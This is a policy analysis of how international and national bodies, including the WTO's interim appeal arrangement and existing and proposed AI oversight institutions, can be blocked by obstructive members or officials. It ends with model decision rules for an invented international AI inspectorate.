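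When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement had 62 of the WTO's 166 members, covering 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The European Union and its 27 states make up 28 of the 62. China, Japan, Britain and Brazil take part, while the United States, India, Indonesia and South Korea do not. The trade figure presumably includes participants' trade with outsiders, which the arrangement does not cover. If participants traded with every economy in proportion to its size, only about 36 per cent of world trade (0.604²) would be between participants.

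The arrangement has produced two awards. In 2022 arbitrators ruled largely for the EU against Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Colombia's first attempt to comply failed, and it repealed the duties only in March 2026, eight years after imposing them. According to the European Commission's *Access to Colombia’s frozen fries market restored for EU exporters* (2026), this was the first case to reach full compliance, and it affected exports worth about €19.3 million a year. In July 2025 arbitrators decided a larger dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad. They reversed key parts of the panel's reasoning and found China in breach, according to the legal news site JD Supra. China had agreed in advance to accept the result, which suggests that major powers will sometimes agree to be bound.

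Two cases in six years is a small number, but a court also works by discouraging breaches. In *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?*, the Oxford political scientist Krzysztof Pelc compared trade measures between pairs of countries over time. Participants imposed fewer new barriers on one another and opened their markets more, and the effect grew. Countries that join may already have been on better terms, so the comparison does not show that joining caused the difference. He also found that governments joined mainly when they had many foreign barriers to challenge. The United States had fewer, so it had little to gain from joining.

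The arrangement does not bind the blocking member. In the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), its participants' ministers promise binding settlement only for "any disputes among us". The United States can still appeal into the void, as it did against China in February 2026, and smaller outsiders can do the same. Panama appealed against a ruling for Costa Rica in February 2025, and 18 months later Costa Rica could only propose arbitration, according to EFE's *Costa Rica envió a Panamá una propuesta para solucionar disputa comercial* (2026). Outsiders sometimes agree to arbitration. In June 2026 Indonesia and the European Union provided for possible appeal arbitration in their palm oil dispute, as the European Union told other members.

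The EU has added a threat for those that do not. Since 2021, its law has allowed trade sanctions against a country that loses to it before a panel and then appeals into the void. Pelc considers such retaliation illegal under WTO rules but compares it to American unilateralism in the 1980s, which helped bring about the WTO's court.

The arrangement also has veto points. Participants choose the pool of arbitrators by consensus, so one of them could hold up its renewal. The WTO pays the arbitrators from its budget, and the United States has used objections to that budget before. The United States dismissed the arrangement as an "ersatz Appellate Body", and some former negotiators argue that it changes the dispute rules, which would need every member's consent. Two of the three arbitrators in the Chinese case issued their award seven weeks after they had left the pool, repeating a practice that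 the United States attacked in the Appellate Body.

Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the WTO's Appellate Body to stay closed for years and hope that the MPIA will one day cover all members. Talks on reviving the Appellate Body have stalled, and the EU said in July 2026 that conditions for resuming them had not improved (EEAS, *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, 2026). If the MPIA works well enough for the EU and China, they may also become less impatient to revive the Appellate Body.

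### Watching North Korea from outside the UN

After Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea, eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024. They are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States.

The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. It said that in 2024 Russian ships had carried as many as nine million artillery and rocket rounds from North Korea, and that North Korea had also sent at least 100 ballistic missiles. The second, in October, covered cybercrime and North Koreans who work abroad in IT under false identities. It estimated that North Korea had stolen about $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025.

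The UN panel had eight experts, including one Russian and one Chinese, and any of them could dispute its findings. The new team has no such disputes to resolve, so it could devote a whole report to Russia's breaches. But it lacks the panel's standing. The Security Council had called on all states to help the panel, whereas nobody has to answer the team's questions, and Russia and China can dismiss its reports as the work of their rivals. Governments that trusted the panel because its members disagreed with one another have less reason to trust a group of American allies.

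| | Interim appeal arrangement | Monitoring team |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 62 WTO members | 11 governments |
| What it has produced | Two awards | Reports on arms trade with Russia and on cybercrime |
| Blocking member | United States | Russia |
| Does it bind the blocking member? | No | No |
| Does it observe the blocking member? | No | Yes |

The monitoring team could keep observing Russia because ships, missiles and stolen cryptocurrency leave traces that outsiders can follow. Much of an AI oversight body's work would be harder to do from outside. Analysts can use satellite images to find a large data centre and estimate its power supply, but not to tell whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers.

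A workaround also has to withstand pressure from the state it bypasses. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, European governments created INSTEX, a barter system for trading with Iran without dollars. Pelc notes that most accounts judge it a failure, largely because European banks feared provoking Washington. The MPIA needs cooperation only from the two governments in a dispute.

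### Why fewer vetoes can mean fewer members

A government compares what it gains by joining a body with what it may lose by being outvoted. Let b be the benefit of membership compared with staying out, p the chance that the others adopt a decision it would have vetoed, and L the loss from that decision. It joins if

b > p · L

With a veto, p is zero, so any positive benefit is enough for a government to join. Suppose the benefit b is 10 and the loss L is 40. If the chance of losing such a vote is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 8 and the government joins. If a charter makes the government easier to outvote and the chance rises to 30 per cent, the expected loss is 12 and it stays out. Every rule that removes a veto raises p and so makes staying out more attractive.

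Under the whaling treaty, Norway opted out of a decision and remained a member, while Japan eventually left. When the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling, Norway used its right to object, so the halt does not bind it and it still hunts whales. Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. In September 2018 members voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to resume commercial whaling, and Japan left the following June. Leaving freed it to hunt commercially in its own waters, but it stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

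The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments obey most treaties because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. A body that gives every powerful state a veto may therefore have full membership and good compliance without changing much. Russia has stayed in the OPCW despite losing votes there, which shows that a powerful state does not always leave a body that can overrule it. It may stay to defend itself, to learn what others know, or to avoid the embarrassment of leaving.

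In AI, a state could be better off outside the oversight body than in it. If members slow down their most dangerous work, a state that stays out benefits from the added safety and also gets a chance to overtake them. Drafters who remove vetoes therefore have to increase the benefits of membership or the disadvantages of leaving.

### Notice periods and duties that survive withdrawal

| Treaty | Notice | What outlasts membership |
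|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Responsibility for earlier breaches, but no inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Duties under other law, such as the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons |
| European Convention on Human Rights | 6 months | Claims about acts before the exit |
| Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) | 1 year | Matters the court was already considering |

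Duties that survive withdrawal can matter years later, but mainly when a later government wants to honour them. The Philippines left the ICC in March 2019, while the court's prosecutor was examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague over killings from before the withdrawal. By then he had left office and his family had fallen out with his successor's. Russia stopped being bound by the European Convention in September 2022. The court in Strasbourg still rules on Russia's earlier acts, but Russia ignores the rulings.

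The notice period for leaving an AI agreement should be longer than the time needed to do what the agreement forbids. Three months is too short if a training run takes four, since a state could announce its exit, start the run and finish it soon after its duties end. A year would be safer, with an inspection of every declared site as soon as notice arrives and a rule that a state that suspends its notice must restart the full period if it later decides to leave, though each of these terms also makes a cautious government slower to sign.

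### Tying trade to membership

Members can raise b by reserving something valuable for one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside it. American chemical companies feared losing up to $600 million in sales a year and pressed the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate approved it in April 1997, days before it took effect. The Montreal Protocol bans trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, which gave reluctant countries a strong reason to join.

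Such a tie lasts only while members maintain it. The United States ended foreign fishing in its waters in 1988, so Japan lost the access for which it had given up its whaling objection. A large enough outsider can also wait for an exemption. Nuclear suppliers agreed in 1992 that, apart from the five recognised nuclear powers, they would sell reactors and fuel only to states that accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. In 2008, under strong American pressure, they exempted India, which had never joined the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons.

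Advanced AI chips are a promising benefit to reserve for members, because production depends on a few companies. Nvidia and other American firms design most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. If those three governments allowed sales only to members, most other countries would have good reason to join. Withholding chips would give members no hold over the United States, however, and China is already spending heavily to make its own, which a ban would give it more reason to do.

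Exporters could also attach the duty to accept inspections to the chips themselves. Some of the IAEA's older agreements cover particular reactors or material, and still apply in India, Israel and Pakistan, none of which has joined the NPT. These inspections continue for as long as the equipment or material is there, whatever treaties the country leaves. A chip contract could require the buyer to accept inspections for as long as it uses the chips, and let the exporter stop spare parts and software updates if the buyer refuses. Since data centres replace their chips every few years, the duty would gradually lapse unless the country kept buying.

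## The AI oversight bodies that exist or are proposed

Governments have set up several international bodies for AI, but only the European Union's can require a company to open its models to inspection. The rest advise governments, compare test results or offer training. No government has had much reason to obstruct these bodies yet, so their founding texts are a better guide than their short records to how they would cope with obstruction.

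### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who serve as individuals and publish one summary report a year. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States requested the vote and, with Paraguay, voted against. One resolution had created both the panel and the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the US delegate called them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to UN Press. The WTO's Appellate Body lost all its members because appointments require consensus. Under the same rule, the US objection alone would have left the panel without members.

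The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has the Secretary-General invite applications and recommend 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints. In February the Assembly voted on the list as a whole. Ukraine had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. It could not vote against him without also voting against the other 39, so it abstained.

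The procedure depends heavily on the Secretary-General, because nobody else may propose names if the Secretary-General's list never comes. The resolution asks for the list "in a time-bound manner" but sets no date. The United States could not stop the Assembly in February, but its veto over the choice of Secretary-General gives it a say in who draws up the next list.

That list will matter more than usual, because all 40 terms end on 11 February 2029. The resolution does not stagger the terms, keep members in office until successors arrive, or set a procedure for filling seats that fall vacant early. If the appointments are late, the panel will have no members on 12 February.

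The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference during a review at its 82nd session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. If governments don't agree until the end of that session, the Secretary-General will have about 150 days to find 40 experts and get them through a vote. The first appointments took 170 days from the founding resolution.

The resolution says only that the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the panel's continuation. It does not say what happens if the Assembly makes no decision, which one more sentence in 2025 would have settled. Since the text sets no end date, the more natural reading is that the panel continues. A government that wanted to end it could still argue that members had agreed to a three-year experiment, and a Secretary-General short of money might welcome that argument.

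The resolution also sets no voting rule or quorum for the panel's own meetings. Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided. If they chose consensus, any one of the 40 could hold up a sentence. If each member independently had a 98 per cent chance of accepting a disputed passage, all 40 would accept it only about 45 per cent of the time (0.98^40). Scientists are easier to persuade than delegations acting on government instructions, but a panel with members from rival powers would be safer from deadlock if a majority could adopt a text and print the dissents.

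Governments have no formal way to edit the report. The panel presents it at the Global Dialogue and updates the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". By contrast, the member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) approve the summary of each report line by line, by consensus, and oil exporters have used those sessions to soften the wording. The IPCC's defenders answer that governments can't easily disown a summary they have approved. The AI panel has given up that advantage for independence, which seems the better choice while one of the two leading AI powers rejects the whole exercise.

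Funding is the panel's weakest point. The Secretary-General must support it "within existing resources", meaning with staff the UN already pays, at a time when the UN is cutting posts. The panel has no budget line that a hostile member could strike out, but its staff have no protection either, and the largest payers can hurt it by paying their general UN dues late. The resolution also encourages voluntary contributions from states, foundations and the private sector. It requires these contributions to be public but does not cap them, so an AI company could become the main funder of the panel that assesses AI's risks. Candidates must disclose financial interests, and members must keep doing so, but donors face no such requirement.

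The panel has nonetheless started work. The United Nations' July summary of its preliminary report (2026) promises an assessment of the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. The panel began easily partly because its mandate is limited. It covers only non-military AI, synthesises existing research and may not prescribe policy. It also has no right to request anything from companies or governments, so they have nothing to refuse.

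The Global Dialogue is easier to obstruct. The co-chairs of its second meeting, in New York in 2027, must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities. The resolution sets no voting rule for this either, and UN negotiators usually take such wording to mean consensus. One government could then block any substantive understanding. The co-chairs could still issue their own summaries, which need nobody's approval.

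### The organisation in Shanghai

China has sponsored its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 with Guterres in attendance, according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Iran, Vietnam and others signed soon afterwards, and by November WAICO had 38 founding members. The United States and the EU's member states have not joined.

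WAICO's purpose is mainly to spread AI rather than to police it. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's priorities as training and technology for developing countries, matching AI suppliers with customers, and support for the UN's work. The agreement also mentions mitigating risks and respecting national sovereignty. A member that expects to receive computing power and training from WAICO has little reason to paralyse it, but that would change quickly if WAICO began checking how its members use AI.

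The agreement creates a Council to take decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC reported that the organisation was still finalising its leadership and governance after the signing, and neither SESEC nor the ministry gives a voting rule, a quorum or a scale of dues. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study from the month before the signing, compared several AI governance institutions by whether they had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, decision rules and a defined membership, and ranked WAICO last. WAICO's charter and membership have since taken shape, but the study's questions about who pays and who decides still matter.

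The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, an older security and economic group with headquarters in Beijing, suggests one way WAICO might make decisions. It adopts a decision if no member objects. All of its ten members except India have joined WAICO, and their diplomats may well favour the same rule there. If each of WAICO's 38 members independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would accept it about 68 per cent of the time. Under this rule Russia, which has blocked agendas at the weapons talks in Geneva, could also block decisions at WAICO.

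The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank weights votes by capital instead. China holds about 26 per cent of the votes and the bank's biggest decisions need 75 per cent, so China is the only member that can block them alone. Smaller members have put up with this because they wanted the loans. A similar arrangement for WAICO would remove 37 of the 38 vetoes, leaving only China's.

Whatever the Council's rule turns out to be, China will have other ways to stop the organisation. As host, it controls visas and the building, and it will probably pay most of the early costs. It could leave the Secretariat short of money by withholding its dues, which Russia could not do. China proposed the organisation and has shown no sign of wanting to do this. The risk is greater for members who might want WAICO to look into something China would prefer to leave alone.

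The standing committee of China's national legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily (2026). China was the first founding member to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by the Chinese financial outlet Yicai (2026), said the approval showed China's commitment to setting up the organisation. None of these accounts gives the number of ratifications the agreement needs to take effect. A high number, or a list of states that must ratify as in the nuclear test ban treaty, would let reluctant signatories hold up the organisation without voting against it.

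### The European Union's three bodies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides oversight among bodies that a single government would struggle to stop. The European AI Board has one representative from each of the 27 member states, appointed for a three-year term that can be renewed once. The representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure, including its voting rules, by a two-thirds majority. The Board gives advice and opinions but cannot veto a case against a company, so a government that captured it would gain little.

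The European Commission oversees the largest models through its AI Office, a Commission department with no seats that governments could leave vacant. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that denies the office access to its model risks the same fine.

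The defaults also favour oversight. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities that could pose a systemic risk, which brings extra duties on testing and security. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees. If the Commission doesn't respond, the duties stay in force, but the developer can still sell the model because it doesn't need prior clearance.

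A panel of independent scientists can prompt the AI Office to act. The Commission set the panel's size at 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the office a "qualified alert". The Commission, which also selects the experts, then decides whether to open an assessment.

The Commission is therefore the body that could stop the whole system. Its 27 members decide by majority, so one reluctant commissioner can't block a fine, but the president sets the agenda and can leave a case waiting. The Trump administration has repeatedly threatened tariffs over European rules for American technology companies, and a Commission that wants a trade deal can delay cases without a vote. Nobody outside the Commission can force it to open a case against a particular developer. A court can review a fine after the Commission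 has imposed one, but it has much less to review if the Commission never opens a case.

Defenders of the design rightly point out that somebody accountable has to choose priorities, and that the European Parliament can dismiss the entire Commission. But Parliament has never used that power and is very unlikely to use it over one AI model.

National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The Act told each member state to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the date. A government that names nobody leaves the rules unenforced on its own territory without having to oppose them. The Commission can sue, but the process is slow. Under the EU's law on online platforms, states had to name and empower their regulators by February 2024, and the Commission took five that had not complied to court fifteen months later,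 in May 2025.

The Act limits the damage to other countries through a default much like the WTO's negative consensus. When one state's authority bans a dangerous system, it notifies the others. If neither the Commission nor another authority objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other states must restrict the product too. If one of them objects, the Commission decides, normally within six months. A state without an authority therefore cannot delay a ban by staying silent, although it may have nobody to carry out the ban at home.

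Member states have more influence over the Commission's detailed rules, which go through committees like the ones that vote on genetically modified crops. A deadlock there also usually ends with the Commission deciding.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires its parties to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Non-member states can join, and the United States, Japan and Canada have signed. The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, so no single state can stop it from taking effect. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed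 that the EU join (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025).

A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of each party, oversees the convention. It can recommend how to apply the convention, help settle disputes and hold public hearings. Each party has to report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference has no inspectors and no power to punish.

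The drafters made it hard to stop the Conference from meeting, but they were less careful about what happens when it meets. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it whenever necessary, and must do so if the Council's governing Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties asks. The Conference has to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the convention taking effect, and the convention has no provision for what follows if it fails. The parties to the UN climate convention have been unable to agree on their rules of procedure since the 1990s.

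The rules of procedure would normally set the quorum and the voting threshold, and the Conference has to settle the format of the parties' reports in accordance with them. A single party that dislikes the treaty could leave all of these open by objecting at the first meeting, and could plausibly say that it only wanted a few more months to consider the text. The drafters could have added a model set of rules that applied until the parties agreed on others, as the WTO does with a panel's terms of reference.

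Requiring consensus at that point has a reasonable case behind it. Voting thresholds decide who wins later disputes, and states may refuse to join a body if a majority can change the thresholds in its first week. But the same reasoning supports fixing the rules in the treaty instead, so that each state can read them before it ratifies.

The convention handles money and membership better. The Council of Europe provides the secretariat, and parties that are not Council members pay a contribution, so the Conference does not depend on a single funder. The Conference may also restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for serious violations, which seems to be a response to Russia's expulsion in 2022. Amendments need every party's acceptance, and any party may leave on three months' notice.

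Each party must also set up its own mechanism to oversee compliance at home. But the duties are general. Governments choose how to deal with private companies and need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security. A state with strong objections can remain a party and do very little, which is one reason a determined attempt to paralyse the Conference seems unlikely.

### The network of safety institutes

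A looser arrangement links the government institutes that test AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later ten members launched an international network in San Francisco: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network has no treaty, budget or assembly. Members run joint tests, agree on methods and share what they learn.

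The network takes no binding decisions, so one member can block very little. Kenya and Singapore, for example, could test how models behave in Swahili without permission from the United States. A government that loses interest simply stops attending. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain took over as coordinator.

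The individual institutes are far more exposed to political change than the network. The American institute had no statute behind it when the Trump administration took office, so the Commerce Secretary did not need Congress when he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and narrowed its focus to national security and American competitiveness. Britain's institute is part of a government department and became the AI Security Institute in the same way. Both changes were lawful and the new priorities are defensible, but the changes show how quickly one minister can redirect an institute that other countries rely on.

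The institutes' other weak point is access to models, which began with voluntary agreements such as those the American institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. A developer that dislikes a finding can hand over its next model late, or to a different institute. Companies reply that a voluntary system lets testers see unreleased models and confidential details that a lawyer would advise a company to withhold from a regulator. They are partly right, since testers learn more from a company's engineers than from documents produced under threat of a fine, but the system works only as long as both sides want it to.

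China is not a member, although Chinese companies make the strongest openly available models. Because the network does not vote, inviting China would add little risk of a blockade. It is less clear whether members would still share sensitive test results with everyone. They might move those conversations to a smaller group.

### A treaty with a veto for every council member

The most ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders believe that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 its researchers Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs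 above 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 needed in 2022. The coalition would also stop research that brings superintelligence closer and track AI chips to check that members comply. Each member of the treaty's Executive Council would have a veto.

Most drafters learn from the WTO to avoid vetoes, but the treaty may need them to get both Washington and Beijing to sign. The ban is also the treaty's default, so large training runs stay illegal if the council can't agree.

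But a fixed limit on computation becomes looser over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, 10^24 operations would achieve what had taken eight times as many at the start. The draft prohibits some kinds of research to slow this. To the extent that the prohibition fails, the limit has to be lowered to have the same effect. If lowering it takes a council decision, any member can block the change, so the veto that protected the ban now lets it weaken. With a schedule of automatic reductions, the limit would instead fall unless the council agreed to stop it.

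A veto over the daily work would do even more damage, because inspections, appointments and the budget all need fresh decisions. A member suspected of hiding a data centre would have a motive to block the inquiry, and a ban that nobody can verify would not last long between two governments that distrust each other. Decisions also become harder to reach as more members hold a veto. If each member independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a decision, a council of two agrees about 90 per cent of the time and a council of fifteen about 46 per cent.

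The researchers write that the political will does not yet exist, and some of the draft's critics would say its details do not matter because no government is close to signing. The case for working them out early is that a frightening accident could change minds within weeks, and negotiators in a hurry tend to copy whatever text is at hand, including any veto in it.

Others object to the aim, arguing that if superintelligence is far off, or if its benefits outweigh its dangers, a ban that any one power can prolong indefinitely is a terrible default. They add that a country behind in AI could use its veto to hold back the leaders long after the danger had passed. The drafters can answer that council members would still have reasons to want the medicines and growth that safe systems could bring. But a government that cares most about its relative position may not be persuaded by those benefits,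 so the strength of this answer depends on which governments sit on the council.

### National regulators

A national regulator has no foreign members to block it, and the law that creates it usually gives it real powers over companies. However, its own government could paralyse it.

In the United States, the states have moved first. California's law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, but only the state's attorney general can sue for it, so one official can leave the law unenforced. However, Californians elect the attorney general, and the governor can't dismiss one for bringing an unwelcome case. The law protects employees who report dangers but, unlike American election law,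 doesn't let outsiders sue a developer when the state does nothing.

New York's law, signed that December, creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, with its main duties due to start in January 2027. The governor appoints the department's head, with the state senate's consent. An office inside an established department has no board, so it can't lose a quorum, and it can borrow staff and lawyers who know how to supervise large companies. But the department could neglect the office in favour of its other work if a future governor loses interest.

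The federal government also has ways to stop both. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress can override them by statute. Developers reasonably complain about having to follow many different state laws, and a single federal standard would be simpler. But if Congress overrode the state laws without creating a federal regulator, nobody would be in charge.

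In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems. It would forbid developers to deploy a system without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so either chamber could close it by not acting, and a president could veto its renewal. The president can also dismiss the secretary of energy at will. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, members of an independent commission would probably have little more protection, so Congress gives up less independence than it once would have by choosing a department.

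Australia plans to create a regulator that could impose significant penalties and to place six safety duties on developers of the most advanced models, EconoTimes reported in November 2026. The government had set no date for introducing the law and will need other parties' votes to pass it in the Senate. The drafters still have time to decide whether a minister can direct the regulator or remove its head.

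South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. The science ministry enforces it, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible amount for a large developer. The mandate limits enforcement, rather than any one person's obstruction, though the ministry could extend the grace period by itself.

Since 2023, China's Cyberspace Administration has required companies to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment. It answers to the Communist Party's leadership, which makes it the easiest regulator on this list to redirect from above. It is also the hardest to block from outside, because no legislature, court or company can paralyse it. Its assessments have focused on political content at least as much as on accidents.

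### The rules compared

The table covers bodies that already operate or whose founding agreements governments have signed, with California as the national example. It marks where a founding text leaves out a rule. The WAICO details come from the summaries by SESEC and China's foreign ministry.

| Body | Appointment | Decision rule | Quorum | Money | Expiry | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
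| UN scientific panel | Secretary-General proposes 40 names, General Assembly votes | Resolution silent | Resolution silent | Existing UN staff, voluntary gifts | All terms end 11 February 2029; review in 2027–28 | The Secretary-General, by sending no list; large payers, by withholding UN dues |
| WAICO | Leadership not settled at signing | Council decides; summaries give no voting rule | Not in the summaries | Not in the summaries | Not in the summaries | China, as host; any member, if the Council adopts consensus |
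| EU AI Board | One representative per member state, for three years | Set by its own rules, which need two thirds | Left to its own rules | EU budget | None | No single state, but it only advises |
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Commission staff | Majority of commissioners | Majority of commissioners | EU budget | None | The Commission, by not opening cases |
| Council of Europe's Conference of the Parties | Each party sends representatives | Consensus to adopt its rules; later votes depend on them | Left to its rules | Council of Europe, plus contributions from outside parties | None | Any party, until the rules are agreed |
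| Network of institutes | Each government names its own | None | None | Each government pays for its own institute | None | No single state; a minister can redirect an institute, and a company can refuse voluntary tests |
| California's frontier AI law | Voters elect the attorney general | Attorney general decides alone | Not applicable | State budget | None | The attorney general, by not suing; Congress, by overriding the law |

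## Two model sets of rules, tested against a determined blocking member

Most of the gaps in these founding texts would take a sentence or two to close. The rules below close them for two invented bodies, an international AI inspectorate and a national AI commission. They are illustrations that use round numbers, and real negotiators would have good reasons to change many of them.

### The inspectorate's rules

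The inspectorate has 60 member states, each with one vote in an assembly that elects a council of 21 states. It also has a director-general and a panel of nine independent experts. Members must declare large training runs and stay below agreed limits on computing power, and inspectors check that they do. The inspectorate spends $100 million a year, $60 million of it on inspections. The five members with the most AI computing are called "host states".

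| Decision | Rule | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Start an inspection | Goes ahead unless 16 of the 21 council members vote to stop it | Inspectors leave after 24 hours |
| Send the inspectors' report to members | No vote | The director-general sends it within 14 days |
| Find a breach | Two thirds of the council's votes cast, with at least 11 in favour | The assembly votes after 60 days |
| Agendas, dates and observers | Majority of votes cast | The chair's proposal applies |
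| Change the size of training run that members must declare | Approved unless a member objects within 30 days; then two thirds of votes cast in the assembly | The change takes effect |
| Impose a penalty or a new limit | Two thirds of votes cast in the assembly, including three of the five host states | Existing limits follow the charter's timetable |
| Adopt the budget | Two thirds of votes cast in the assembly | Last year's budget continues, adjusted for inflation |

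The standing rules are as follows.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Terms | Experts serve nine years, with one term ending each year; the director-general serves six; nobody serves twice |
| Appointments | Repeated majority ballots in the assembly |
| Holdover | Up to one year |
| Appointing authority | After 90 days, the president of the International Court of Justice, or the next most senior judge available, fills the post from a list that members have already supplied |
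| Quorum | Council: 11 members, or seven at a second meeting a week later. Panel: a majority of the experts in office, never fewer than three |
| Money | Assessed contributions, with no member paying more than 10 per cent; a reserve of 40 per cent of a year's budget |
| Mandate | No end date; a review every five years; three quarters of members can close the inspectorate |
| Start | 90 days after any 25 states ratify |
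| Leaving | One year's notice |

Each member pays 40 per cent of its yearly dues into the reserve when it joins. This makes joining more expensive, but a reserve built up slowly would be nearly empty in the early years, when a large payer might be most tempted to test the new body.

An equivalent rule for finding a breach would require at least 18 of the IAEA Board's 35 votes. The Board's four resolutions on Iran between June 2025 and September 2026 would all have met it, though the two from 2025, with 19 votes each, would have had only one vote to spare. At the inspectorate, once 11 members supported a finding, at least six would have to vote against it to defeat it.

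### Wording from existing treaties

The inspection rule adapts the Chemical Weapons Convention, including its sentence that the council's "deliberations shall not delay the inspection process". The accuser and the accused cannot vote. If both sit on the council, four of the other 19 members can ensure that an inspection goes ahead by not voting to stop it. Under the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, by contrast, at least 30 of the 51 council members would have to approve an inspection, so an abstention would help the accused.

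Because governments have never used the convention's procedure, the inspectorate's charter also lets the director-general request an inspection if a majority of the experts agree.

Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, headed *The Organization*, the chair of the annual conference postpones a disputed vote for 24 hours so that members can try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide. The possibility of a vote seems to make consensus easier. The OPCW's council has "generally been guided by the principle of consensus", according to OPCW's *Executive Council*. When members gave their Director-General, Fernando Arias, a second term, one state spoke against it but did not formally object, as The Trench's *OPCW* reported. An objection would probably only have led to a vote that the state would lose.

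The same article treats any question as one of substance unless two thirds decide that it is procedural. This settles disputes over which decisions are procedural, but it favours whoever wants the higher threshold. A third of the members could make a disagreement about an agenda require a two-thirds vote. The inspectorate's charter instead lists the procedural questions.

Article VII of the test ban treaty, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), has useful wording for technical changes. A change the council recommends takes effect unless a state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, the next conference can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority. But the treaty allows up to 90 days for the council's recommendation, another 90 for objections and normally 180 more before the change takes effect. That is about a year, which is too slow for a field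 in which the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months or so. The inspectorate allows 30 days for each step.

The charter's timetable accounts for the same trend by halving the limit on training runs every eight months for the first four years. After these six halvings, the limit would be one sixty-fourth of its starting level. If the trend continued, the limit would still allow models of roughly the same ability as at the start.

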